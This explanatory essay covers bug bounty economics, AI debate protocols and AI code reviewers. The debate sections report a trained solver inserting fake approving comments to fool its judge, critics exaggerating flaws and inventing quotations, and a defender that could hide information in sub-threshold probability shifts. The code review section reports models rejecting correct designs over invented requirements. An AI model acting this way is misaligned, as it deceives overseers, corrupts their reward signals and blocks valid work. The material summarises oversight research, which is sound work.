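Bug bounties allow a more exact comparison of savings and losses, because attackers exploit some of the flaws that researchers don't report. In *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2026) model a race between researchers and attackers to find these flaws. The software vendor first chooses a release date and two bounties, one for severe bugs and one for the rest. Hackers then decide how hard to search. Expert researchers and criminal attackers compete for the severe bugs, while less expert researchers look only for minor ones.

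Only the first to find a bug gains from it. A researcher who finds it first earns the bounty and some reputation, while an attacker who finds it first profits from exploiting it, which costs the vendor much more than the bounty. A higher bounty makes researchers search harder, which improves their chance of finding a bug before attackers do. Gal-Or and colleagues show that a bounty program raises the vendor's expected profit whenever their conditions for a workable program hold, because it replaces some expected breach losses with smaller bounty payments.

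They caution that a vendor benefits most if it can check and fix bugs promptly, and that more reports can otherwise clog its queue without making it much safer. But their profit formula doesn't charge the vendor for checking reports, and it doesn't charge researchers for getting past a platform's entry rules. Oyama and colleagues add both costs. Their version of the vendor's cost has three parts:

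cost = breach damage + bounties for severe bugs + triage

Triage equals the number of experts, times the effort each puts into searching, times the "triage burden", β (beta). The burden combines how many reports a unit of searching produces with how much work each report takes. It is in the model's own units, so a β of 0.2 does not mean 20 cents a report.

An expert joins the program if her payoff, which is her expected reward minus the effort of searching, at least covers the participation cost. Each newcomer makes the race more crowded and lowers everyone's payoff, so experts keep joining until the payoff equals the participation cost. If the platform raises that cost, experts leave until the payoff for those who remain rises to match it. Attackers never file a report, so the cost doesn't apply to them and all of them stay.

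### The base case

Oyama and colleagues' main example has ten attackers and a 50% chance that a severe bug remains in the released software. A breach costs the vendor 30 units, and the bounty is 20.46. When the platform raises the participation cost from 0.1285 to 0.1750, the pool of experts shrinks from 25.8 to 8.8. Oyama and colleagues chose these values to produce a large fall, so the size of the fall is not a forecast.

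In this example, the effort of each remaining expert equals the square root of the participation cost, so it rises from about 0.36 to 0.42. That is far too little to make up for the experts who left. Total searching, the number of experts times their effort, falls from about 9.3 to 3.7. What this does to the vendor's cost depends on the triage burden:

| Triage burden (β) | Vendor's cost before the rise | Vendor's cost after it | Change |
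|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.20 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.40 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.80 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

When triage is free, the stricter rules raise the vendor's cost by 1.18. The paper's figures imply that the vendor pays about 2.4 less in bounties but loses about 3.6 more to breaches. Triage doesn't affect either amount, so any saving on triage offsets the 1.18. Total searching falls by about 5.6, which saves 5.6β in triage. That saving equals the loss when β is about 0.211 (1.18 / 5.6), so the vendor gains from the stricter rules only if β is higher than that.

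Vendors with more to lose from a breach generally need a heavier triage burden before the rules benefit them. The break-even burden is 0.118 if a breach costs 10 units and 0.849 if it costs 100. The second figure is less informative because, at that level, the higher participation cost drives out every expert, and the vendor gains only because having no reporters costs less than an enormous triage bill. Oyama and colleagues tried 13 variations on the main example and found a positive break-even point in all of them, but in five of them every expert dropped out.

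All these figures assume that the vendor leaves its bounty unchanged. In the base case, a vendor that resets its bounty after the rules change never gains from the new rules. It could already have reduced reports by offering a smaller bounty, which would also have saved money. The platform's rules also reduce reports, but they make each remaining expert more expensive to attract.

At a triage burden of 0.20, for example, such a vendor raises its bounty from 17.34 to 19.67. The increase keeps 42% of its experts, when all of them would otherwise have left, but the vendor's total cost still rises from 14.56 to 14.99. The extra cost shrinks as the triage burden grows and reaches zero at a burden of about 0.302, where the vendor's best choice is a bounty too low to attract anyone. Oyama and colleagues found an exception when a breach costs little and taking part demands so little of experts that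 they do it even without a bounty. The vendor then can't reduce reports by paying less, so stricter rules can help it.

Real vendors probably fall between these two cases, since they can change a bounty but seldom do so immediately. AI-written reports also weaken the argument that a vendor can control its queue through the bounty. The number of these reports rose because AI tools became available, even though bounties had not changed.

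### Why the platform may see an improvement

Each remaining expert does better after the rules tighten. In the base case, with the bounty unchanged, her chance of being first to a severe bug rises by about a third, from 0.0169 to 0.0230. A platform that tracks the success rate or average earnings of its active researchers would conclude that the rules are working.

The experts' combined chance of being first to a remaining severe bug falls from about 44% (25.8 experts × 0.0169 each) to about 20% (8.8 × 0.0230), even though the average expert's chance rises. The attackers' chance rises from about 58% to 81%. (The totals slightly exceed 100% because the race formula is approximate.) The average expert succeeds more often because most of her competitors have gone, which also helps the attackers.

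The vendor's accounts are misleading in a similar way. They immediately show lower spending on bounties and triage, but the additional breaches may take years to appear, and breaches are rare enough that a few more could be due to chance. A fall in valid reports is easier to notice, though the vendor may take it as a sign that its software has improved.

A filter that removed only worthless reports and deterred no one else would save as much triage work as a general barrier without losing coverage. Oyama and colleagues consider such a filter the better option but admit that it is hard to build. It would also have to reject very few good reports, since wrongful rejections also discourage researchers.

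### What the model leaves out

The parameters are illustrative, and some favour the conclusion that stricter rules do harm. In the base case, attackers gain 96 units from a bug, about three times a researcher's reward, so they reach most bugs first. In practice, attackers exploit only a few percent of disclosed vulnerabilities. When Oyama and colleagues lowered the attackers' gain so that they were first to between 5% and 50% of the bugs, the break-even burden fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. A vendor with a triage burden of 0.20 would lose slightly from the rules in the base case, but would gain or at worst break even with any of these lower attacker gains.

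Researchers and attackers may also compete less directly than the model assumes, because they often look for different bugs with different techniques. Oyama and colleagues cite data from the research organisation RAND in which fewer than 1% of vulnerabilities were found independently by someone else within 90 days, rising to about 40% over fourteen years. A researcher's departure does the vendor less harm if attackers would never have found the bug she was looking for.

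Other omissions may make the rules look worse than they are. The main purpose of the rules is to reduce spam, but every report in the model comes from an expert who is genuinely searching, so the model leaves out the benefit of blocking worthless reports. It also assumes that every report takes the same work to process, which is rarely true.

The model therefore supports the general claim that a participation cost can drive away useful reporters, and that the damage can exceed the savings even when the remaining reporters do better. It doesn't measure the loss of small corrections, because Oyama and colleagues hold everything about non-severe bugs constant, though they expect the rules would also deter people who report those bugs.

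In Gal-Or and colleagues' formula for minor bugs, the bounty that maximises the vendor's profit is half of what the vendor expects to lose if no researcher reports the bug. For an error that a user is certain to run into and that would lose the vendor $40, the bounty is $20, so a modest fee or an hour of work could use up the reporter's whole reward.

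## Does AI debate give a critic any reason to raise a minor flaw?

A debate critic receives a score after each training debate, and training makes whatever scored well more likely next time. The critic will learn to raise minor flaws only if raising them persuades the judge, which depends mostly on what the judge has to decide.

### From a holiday argument to a training method

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate to let people judge answers too complicated for them to check. Two models answer the same question and take turns making short statements, then a human picks the winner. In one example, one model recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The Alaska model points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali model replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until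 one of them can say nothing more to change the judge's mind.

The debate follows a single line of argument. Neither model mentions Bali's nicer beaches, and a model that switches to Hawaii loses. Irving and colleagues designed it this way because a judge can follow one line of argument but not every possible point and reply. As a result, each model leaves out true points that don't belong to its strongest case. Their sample instruction to the judge gave small points a better chance, since it awarded victory to the model that "said the most useful true thing". A model that raised a true minor flaw could then win if its opponent said nothing more useful.

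The only experiment in the 2018 paper used handwritten digits. Two programs competed to convince a classifier that saw only a few pixels of each image, and with six pixels the competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Later researchers tried debates in ordinary language, mostly without training the models to debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that these debates could help when the debaters could quote from a passage the judge could not see. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too.

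Kenton and colleagues extended the mathematics training described earlier. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that did not learn during the experiment. The judge solved about 67% of the test problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge. This imitates a future in which people oversee AI systems more capable than themselves.

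| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, reading only the solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that imitated the judge or the critic and approved its work. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

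Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the two extra points, because outside an experiment nobody would have the true answers needed to know when to stop training. They also warn that the two-point difference is less certain than their statistics suggest, because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

### A true flaw that earns nothing

The judge was instructed to decide only whether the solver's final answer was correct. Suppose the solver writes a minus sign instead of a plus in one line, continues as if it had written the plus, and gets the right answer. If the critic reports the slip and accurately says that it doesn't affect the answer, a careful judge gives all eight votes to the solver and the critic earns nothing, just as it would have by confirming the solution. But if the critic calls the slip fatal and wins one of the eight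 votes, it earns 0.125, and it loses nothing if the judge rejects the claim.

The reader at the bridge kept quiet because reporting that the year was wrong would have taken effort. A critic in an AI debate can raise a flaw with almost no effort, so it has no reason to keep quiet, but it does have a reason to exaggerate.

The trained critic behaved much as these rewards would predict. Its quibbles about the wording of problems occasionally won a few votes but rarely a majority. It also pointed out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, and these objections convinced the judge. Some of those gaps were probably harmless. If so, the critic did raise minor flaws, but it presented them as reasons to reject the whole answer.

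In one published debate about a geometric sequence problem, the solver finds both correct values of x and separately checks the case in which the first term is zero. The critic calls the solver's handling of that case the "single, outcome-changing error". The judge works through the algebra and rules for the solver.

Kenton and colleagues had told this critic to be an "Honest Broker", which meant confirming correct solutions and never misleading the judge. Early in training, it often did confirm them. They told another critic to present the strongest evidence against the solution and never to suggest that the solution was right. After training, both critics attacked and quibbled in the same way, because the reward had overridden the instructions.

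When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers on purpose, training on the reward also led it to ignore that instruction, and it reached a similar peak accuracy. An instruction to report small flaws fairly would therefore probably soon lose its effect if only winning were rewarded.

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong. It learned to do this reasonably well, so ignorance doesn't explain the quibbling. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the true verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were too erratic or because the judge rarely changed its mind. The chance that the judge accepts a true report, p in the earlier formula, may have been low even when the report was about whether the whole answer was right. It could well be lower for a subtle flaw in one line.

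The focus on the final answer also makes the judge's job harder, because a real flaw in the reasoning doesn't prove the answer wrong. The judge may still have to solve the problem itself. Rewarding the critic for any genuine error would let the judge check just one step, but the critic would then get the same reward for the harmless minus sign as for a mistake that ruins the answer.

### Seventy words for a subtle error

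The word limit discourages the critic from raising a minor slip. Kenton and colleagues also instructed it to make one decisive point, stop, and "avoid all other minor issues".

A tight limit can also make a serious error hard to explain. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the solver based its answer on a value that a sum could never take. The critic needed about 70 words to explain that, at that value, an equation that had to have three positive roots would have only one real root. The judge followed the argument and ruled correctly. With a 50-word limit, the critic would have had to cut part of the explanation.

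The case for limits is still strong. If the critic can win almost every debate by writing at length, as it did in the early runs, the solver gets hardly more reward for a correct solution than for a wrong one, and training stops encouraging accuracy. Even when limited to 150 words, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained through debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it.

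They also tested a weaker judge, which could not reason before replying and had to keep its reply under 50 words. Against this judge the critic mostly bluffed, often inventing quotations from the solution. Its valid objections were almost always about places where the solver had copied something wrongly. A copying mistake may be small, but it is easy to prove because the judge only has to compare two lines. When the judge is weak, ease of proof may therefore matter more than severity in determining which valid objections the critic still raises.

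Debates with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar peak accuracy, so longer critiques brought no obvious benefit. Because accuracy here counts only final answers, it would not show whether a tighter limit made the critic leave out true observations about harmless slips. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limits stop the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth, and call for ways to prevent exploitation that give it more room to explain.

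### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues tried a format in which the critic reads the answer and declares whether it agrees, rather than having to attack it. Both debaters can win. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model debating and a weaker one judging, on programming problems and visual puzzles. For comparison, they had the stronger model argue for its own answer without a critic.

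In three of the pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. These judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. When the critics made mistakes, they mostly agreed with wrong answers and seldom invented flaws, nearly the reverse of Kenton and colleagues' trained critic.

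The other two pairs gained nothing. Their critics were no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges did less checking once a critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed for one pair, the judge had checked the answer itself in 67–82% without a critic and 16–31% with one. A judge that summarises objections without checking them has no good way to tell a quibble from a fatal flaw.

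Elasky and colleagues did not train their models on these debates, so their critics' honesty may not be due to the agreeable format. Kenton and colleagues' critic also conceded frequently before the rewards changed its behaviour. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues allowed debates to end in a draw, which might have made attacking less attractive. These runs did no better than having no critic, and some did worse. The same was true when the critic didn't learn alongside the solver. They mention these results only briefly, so the evidence against draws is weak, but the results don't support the idea that a gentler format is enough.

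Letting the critic agree doesn't reward it for raising minor flaws either. It can only agree or disagree, so it can't report that an answer is right but contains a slip. Which flaws count as minor also depends on the grading. A solution to one of the visual puzzles has to match a hidden grid exactly, so a single wrong square makes it wrong, but a clumsy explanation doesn't affect the grade.

Some small corrections still emerged when Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks. The arguments revealed places where the automatic tests did not match the task descriptions, and the researchers used these to build a corrected version of the collection. The debates were about whether programs were right, so they exposed faults in the tests only as a by-product. Those faults led to repairs because the researchers examined the transcripts and not just the verdicts.

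### When one wrong paper changes the conclusion

Mathematical work on debate gives a more exact account of when a small error matters. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI that has written a social-science paper and must defend one of the paper's assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

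Suppose there are 99 papers and the defender says that 66 of them support the assumption. If the assumption fails the test, at most 49 do, so the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim. Li and colleagues use fractions and get exactly 1/4, because two-thirds exceeds a half by a sixth, which is a quarter of two-thirds. Eleven random checks would find at least one false claim about 96% of the time.

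Now suppose the defender says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. One false claim among the 50 is enough to reverse the conclusion, but checking one paper at random has only a one-in-fifty chance of finding it. The critic would need to check 48 of the 50 papers to have a 95% chance.

A mistake about one paper has no effect on the conclusion in one case and reverses it in the other. The critic can still have a reason to report it in both cases, because this debate has different rules from Kenton and colleagues' experiment. After the critic picks a paper, the debate is only about that paper, and the critic wins if the defender was wrong about it. A critic that knows of one false claim among the 66 can pick it and win, even though the other 65 papers would still carry the assumption. This gives the defender a strong reason to get every detail right, but it also means that a defender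 with a sound conclusion can lose because of one careless mistake.

### Arguments that are too sensitive

Li and colleagues let the critic object that the defender's argument is too sensitive, meaning that too few errors would overturn it. If its sensitivity exceeds a limit that everyone accepted in advance, the defender loses immediately, so the critic doesn't have to check 50 papers or find a false claim.

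Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ (rho), measures how sensitive a conclusion is to errors in its supporting claims. Each claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. ρ is the smallest total weight across all the claims that meets this condition. The critic then picks one claim at random, with each claim's probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the conclusion is false, reversing all the false claims would overturn it, so together they weigh at least 1, and the critic picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

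With 66 supporting papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the conclusion, so each paper can have a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, a single error overturns the conclusion, so every paper needs a weight of 1.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Chance that one check finds an error, if the conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
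| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| All 99 steps of a proof must hold | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |

The last row is the kind of calculation where small errors add up, as in the earlier example of 100 dependent steps. Random checking also helps least here, so a critic of a long proof has to know where the mistake is.

Each supporting claim may rest on smaller claims, and the chance of finding an error falls with every layer. With three layers and a ρ of 4 at each, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4) of exposing a false conclusion. About 190 repetitions would raise that to 95%, and a human would settle at most one small question in each. If every claim rested on 99 others, checking everything would mean settling 970,299 questions.

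The limit on ρ works like a minimum severity for the whole argument. Raising it from 4 to 8 would admit more delicate arguments, but the overseer would need about eight times as many repetitions. Li and colleagues prove that no method that learns about human judgement only by asking for answers can do substantially better.

This rule also rejects some true conclusions. If exactly 50 papers support the assumption and the defender describes all of them correctly, the critic can still win by pointing out how narrow the majority is. The defender then needs a more robust argument, which may not exist.

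### Flaws that nobody can find

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea behind this limit in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* to deal with errors that both debaters know exist but neither can locate. Suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater can still insist that it is, divide the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claim that each range contains no factor. At least one of the ten claims is false, but finding out which could take more computing than anyone has.

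In prover-estimator debate, the critic becomes an estimator that gives each of the prover's claims a probability of being true. The prover earns rewards by saying correctly that a probability is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator can put 90% on each without having to find the false one, and the prover has little to gain by challenging any of them.

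The size of the reward depends on the size of the error. If the estimator gives a true claim a probability of 60% in the final round, the prover earns 0.40 by saying the estimate is too low. If the estimator gives it 99%, the prover earns 0.01. Correcting a small error therefore still earns a small reward, which is unusual among the debate rules described here. But if the prover lost a flat 0.02 for each objection, it would stop correcting the small errors and continue correcting the large ones, like the reporters who faced a flat fee.

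Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest prover can win applies only if the prover's argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about the supporting claims create only modest doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability of ρ × ε of being wrong. Li and colleagues showed that ρ equals their own measure of sensitivity. If each of the 66 papers has a 2% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most about an 8% chance of being overturned. If each of 99 necessary steps has a 2% chance of being wrong, the errors could be distributed so that the conclusion is always wrong.

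An estimator can defeat an unstable argument by slightly doubting many of its claims, even if all of them are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They add that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many rough judgements. That seems right for medical studies or legal evidence. It is less convincing for a proof, where the conclusion needs every step but people may be able to check each one exactly.

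Their own paper shows how much can depend on one part of an argument. The first version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected the definition, and all three went on to write the paper on sensitivity.

### Errors too small to object to

Some debate rules punish small corrections instead of just leaving them unrewarded. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a protocol called debate with cross-examination. The defender works through a long computation and states the probability of a particular result at each step. The critic may stop the debate at any step and dispute the stated probability. The judge then estimates the probability from many samples, and the critic wins only if the defender was off by at least a set amount. Otherwise the defender wins the whole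 debate.

The threshold depends on K, a measure of how strongly the final answer responds to small changes along the way. If K is 1, the threshold is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. Suppose the true probability is 50% and the defender says 50.1%. A critic that notices the error is right, but it will almost certainly lose if it objects, so it does better to say nothing.

The threshold is well justified. It is low enough that errors below it should not change the verdict, and it falls as K rises, so the critic can challenge smaller errors when the answer is more sensitive. Lowering it would require many more samples, because detecting errors half as large takes four times as many.

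Holland and colleagues object that the judge can learn more from a debate than the verdict. A defender could shift probabilities at many steps, each by less than the threshold, in a pattern that reveals something about a question nobody is debating. It could influence the judge's beliefs about that question while winning the debate with a correct answer. The information from each step is tiny, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. Halving the shift cuts the information per step to about a quarter, so a defender could compensate by using four times as many steps.

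One proposal is to check for discrepancies that persist across a run of steps. A critic would still lose by objecting to one error of 0.1 points, but a long series of such errors in the same direction could count against the defender. The check requires more work from the judge, and it narrows but does not eliminate the range of shifts a defender can get away with.

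## How do AI reviewers decide that a true finding is too minor to report?

AI code reviewers are language models that read a proposed change to a program and comment on the problems they find. Writing another comment takes almost no extra compute, and unlike critics trained by debate, these reviewers have no opponent to beat. Whether they report a true but minor problem depends on their training, their instructions and any filter between the model and the reader. Developers use all three mainly to save the reader's time.

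### OpenAI's reporting rule

OpenAI trained a reviewer for Codex, its coding system, and explained its reasoning in December 2025. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want a finding's expected benefit to outweigh the cost of checking it and the expected damage from a false alarm. Let p be the chance that the finding is correct, S the cost it would save, V the cost of verifying it and A the cost of a false alarm. The reviewer should report it if

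pS − V − (1 − p)A > 0

V works like the fixed term in the earlier formula, but here the burden falls on the reader, and the model has to take that into account.

Suppose a reviewer of an online shop suspects that customers who click twice may pay twice, and also notices a misspelled word in an error message. Suppose too that checking a finding costs $15 and a false alarm costs $10, both invented figures.

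| | Possible double charge | Misspelled message |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being right | 30% | 99% |
| Cost saved if right | $4,000 | $8 |
| Expected saving | $1,200 | $7.92 |
| Cost of checking | $15 | $15 |
| Expected cost of a false alarm | $7 | $0.10 |
| Net value of reporting | +$1,178 | −$7.18 |

Complete certainty wouldn't save the misspelling, since $8 is still less than $15. Rearranging the rule gives the confidence a finding needs:

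p > (V + A)/(S + A)

The double charge needs 0.6%. The misspelling needs 139%, which is impossible.

The fixed cost of checking causes this result. A misspelling, like the wrong time zone in the earlier example, takes little checking. If checking it costs $1, reporting it is worth $6.82. Grouping ten misspellings into one comment would also help if the reader could check them together. Some true remarks would still not be worth making, such as Trębacz and colleagues' example of a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook, where a correction saves almost nothing.

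The rule lets a reviewer report severe problems on very weak evidence. At a threshold of 0.6%, it could report about 160 suspected double charges for every real one. For the reviewer to wait until it was 50% sure, A would have to be about $3,970, far more than the value of the time lost to one false alarm. A figure that high makes sense only if false alarms also lead people to ignore later comments.

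### Why OpenAI accepts missed bugs

Trębacz and colleagues believe that false alarms lead developers to stop using a review tool. They argue that a slow, noisy or cumbersome system "will be bypassed", so they accepted modestly lower recall to get comments that developers would trust. They present this as a lesson from experience and do not compare how many people kept using noisier and quieter versions.

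In deployment, developers change their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments, and more than 80% of reactions to comments are positive. The reviewer leaves comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a further change, compared with 53% for human-written code. The comments that developers ignore may be wrong, or correct but too minor to act on.

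None of these figures includes findings the reviewer withheld. OpenAI measured recall, but only on problems people had already confirmed, so its test would not include a flaw that earlier reviewers had left out as too small.

OpenAI wants the opposite behaviour from the automated checks it uses to train models that write code. These should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they are somewhat oversensitive. No person has to read each finding, so V is close to zero and even the misspelling is worth $7.82. Trębacz and colleagues keep these checks separate from the reviewer that people use, because a model trained to satisfy an oversensitive check may become too cautious or adopt a style that frustrates users.

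On the code-sharing site GitHub, Codex posts only issues it ranks P0 or P1, to keep comments "focused on high-priority risks", according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. A team that wants typos in its documentation reported can add the instruction "Treat typos in docs as P1", according to OpenAI's *Use Codex in GitHub*. Codex then reports typos because the team has made them a high priority, although they do no more harm than before.

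Teams can also tell Codex about problems that only look minor. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of renaming a notification from "completed" to "done". The program still compiles, but other software waiting for the old name stops receiving the notification. With written rules about such local requirements, Codex reported 98% of the required findings in OpenAI's tests, up from 58.3%. Broad rules easily created noise, so Srikanth recommends a few narrow ones.

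### Nitpicks in training, prompts and filters

CriticGPT, an OpenAI model, shows how training can discourage small corrections. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert bugs into code and rate critiques of it. They trained a second model to predict the contractors' overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT by rewarding critiques that the second model scored highly.

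The contractors had instructions to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks. They also rated whether a critique contained any hallucinated bugs or nitpicks, a single question that grouped invented problems with true but trivial ones. Training on such ratings gives a critic an incentive to leave out a small correction, even one that is certainly right.

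McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more hallucinations and nitpicks. To control this tradeoff, they generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and added a bonus to each critique's score for every passage it commented on. Suppose a critique with three comments scores 2.0 and one with five scores 1.7. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter one wins by 2.3 to 2.2. With a bonus of 0.2, the longer one wins by 2.7 to 2.6. Raising the bonus therefore favors critiques with more comments, regardless of whether those comments describe serious bugs or quibbles.

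A prompt can have a similar effect without any retraining. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a guide for developers, the model may respond to "only report high-severity issues" by investigating just as thoroughly, finding the bugs and then not reporting those it considers too minor. Precision typically rises, but measured recall can fall even though the model has become better at finding bugs. In such cases, the threshold causes the entire drop in recall.

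One Anthropic guide recommends asking for every finding, with a confidence level and an estimated severity, and filtering the findings in a separate step. For developers who want a single step, it recommends a concrete cutoff, such as including anything that could cause wrong behaviour or a misleading result and excluding pure style. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* also recommends a separate filtering step, but neither guide includes figures for how many findings a strict prompt removes.

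In a test by CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, Flores and Vijay (2026) compared Opus 4.8 with the company's usual mix of models on 100 code changes. With Opus 4.8, critical findings fell from 35 to 29 and major ones from 119 to 81, while minor findings and nitpicks both roughly doubled. Flores and Vijay's working explanation is that Opus 4.8 followed cautious instructions more literally. But an instruction to report only severe issues should remove minor findings first, and those increased. The test doesn't settle the matter, because the model may instead have rated similar problems as less severe or missed some of the serious ones.

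Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes the code review system the company launched in March 2026. Several AI agents search a code change for bugs in parallel. The system then tries to verify each candidate, discards false positives and ranks the rest by severity. After Anthropic adopted it, the share of the company's code changes receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, so strict filtering can coexist with much more reporting.

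Engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but the real share may be higher because an engineer can ignore a bad comment without marking it. This figure also can't be compared with OpenAI's 52.7%, because a developer may agree with a comment and still not change the code.

Anthropic's code review product labels a finding "Important" if the author should fix it before the change goes in, "Nit" if it is minor but worth fixing, and "Pre-existing" if the bug was already there. These labels let it report a minor finding without making it look urgent. By default, it doesn't check for formatting problems or missing tests. The product's documentation, *Code Review*, also suggests limits that teams can add, such as posting at most five nits and giving only a count of the rest. Another suggested rule is to stop posting new nits after the first review of a change, so that a one-line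 fix doesn't go through seven rounds of review over style.

### How many minor flaws get reported?

In *PRISM*, Phan Phuoc Loc, Huynh La Viet and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI peer reviews of 600 machine-learning papers. They pooled every flaw that any reviewer raised, merged duplicates and had a model check each flaw against the paper. The model then classed the valid flaws as critical, such as a faulty proof, or minor, such as a typo. A reviewer's recall is the share of a paper's pooled flaws that the reviewer mentioned.

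| Reviewer | Recall of critical flaws | Recall of minor flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.311 | 0.253 |
| Reviewer2 | 0.644 | 0.470 |
| DeepReview | 0.349 | 0.231 |
| TreeReview | 0.245 | 0.316 |
| CycleReviewer | 0.223 | 0.179 |
| SEA | 0.197 | 0.208 |

Reviewer2 reported a larger share of the minor flaws than a typical human reviewer did of the critical ones. It also made few false claims, judging by the checking model, which rejected only about 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 raised, compared with about 16.2% for CycleReviewer. Both rates are probably too low, because the checking model seldom rejected vague criticisms. Several people normally review a paper, and together they would find more flaws than a single reviewer does.

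Some AI reviewers, including TreeReview and SEA, reported a larger share of minor flaws than of critical ones. About a quarter of TreeReview's effort went to formatting and clarity. High recall of either kind of flaw doesn't require a specialised system, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model with a single prompt, reached recall of 0.685 for critical flaws and 0.529 for minor ones on a subset of 60 papers.

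These figures, like the reporting delays for New York's street trees, mix flaws that reviewers missed with flaws they chose not to mention. A typo that nobody reported isn't in the pool, so true recall is probably lower. Severity is also hard to judge. Experts and the model agreed only weakly on which flaws were critical (kappa = 0.347, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A filter that removed everything the model called minor would remove some flaws that experts consider critical.

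*CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 code changes on GitHub and counted a code review comment as useful if the developer then addressed the problem. Precision is the share of a tool's comments that developers acted on, and recall is the share of the problems fixed by developers that the tool had pointed out.

Tools that commented more freely caught more problems but also made more suggestions that developers ignored. Cubic Dev AI had the highest precision, at 75.5%, and CodeRabbit the highest recall, at 49.9%. Greptile was second on precision but outside the top five on recall. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks, including Greptile.

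The best tool depends on how much a team minds missing a real problem. The usual combined score is (1 + β²)PR/(β²P + R), where P is precision, R is recall, and a higher β (beta) favours recall. A tool with 80% precision and 30% recall scores 60% at β = 0.5 and 34% at β = 2. A tool with 50% on both scores 50% at either setting, so it ranks below the first tool at β = 0.5 and above it at β = 2. In the benchmark, ten of the 15 ranked tools appeared in the top five under at least one weighting.

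Small corrections do badly on this precision score because it counts a true comment that the developer ignores as a mistake. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that developers dismiss low-severity comments inconsistently. They also had to exclude more than half of the changes, which showed no human activity after the AI review, because nobody could tell whether the developer had rejected the comments or never read them. A company that tuned its reviewer to raise the score would have a reason to remove true minor findings along with false ones.

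### Rejecting correct work

AI reviewers also make the opposite mistake and reject correct work. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, gave 12 models 114 pairs of hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each pair had a correct version and a buggy one, and the models saw one version at a time. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs. In total, they made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs.

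The models made some of these rejections because they misunderstood Verilog. They made others because they had invented requirements, for example about coding conventions, or because they objected to newer but legal forms of the language. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped the weaker models. Combined with an instruction to trace the circuit step by step, it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%. When models gave the verdict first, they sometimes then argued for the opposite conclusion.

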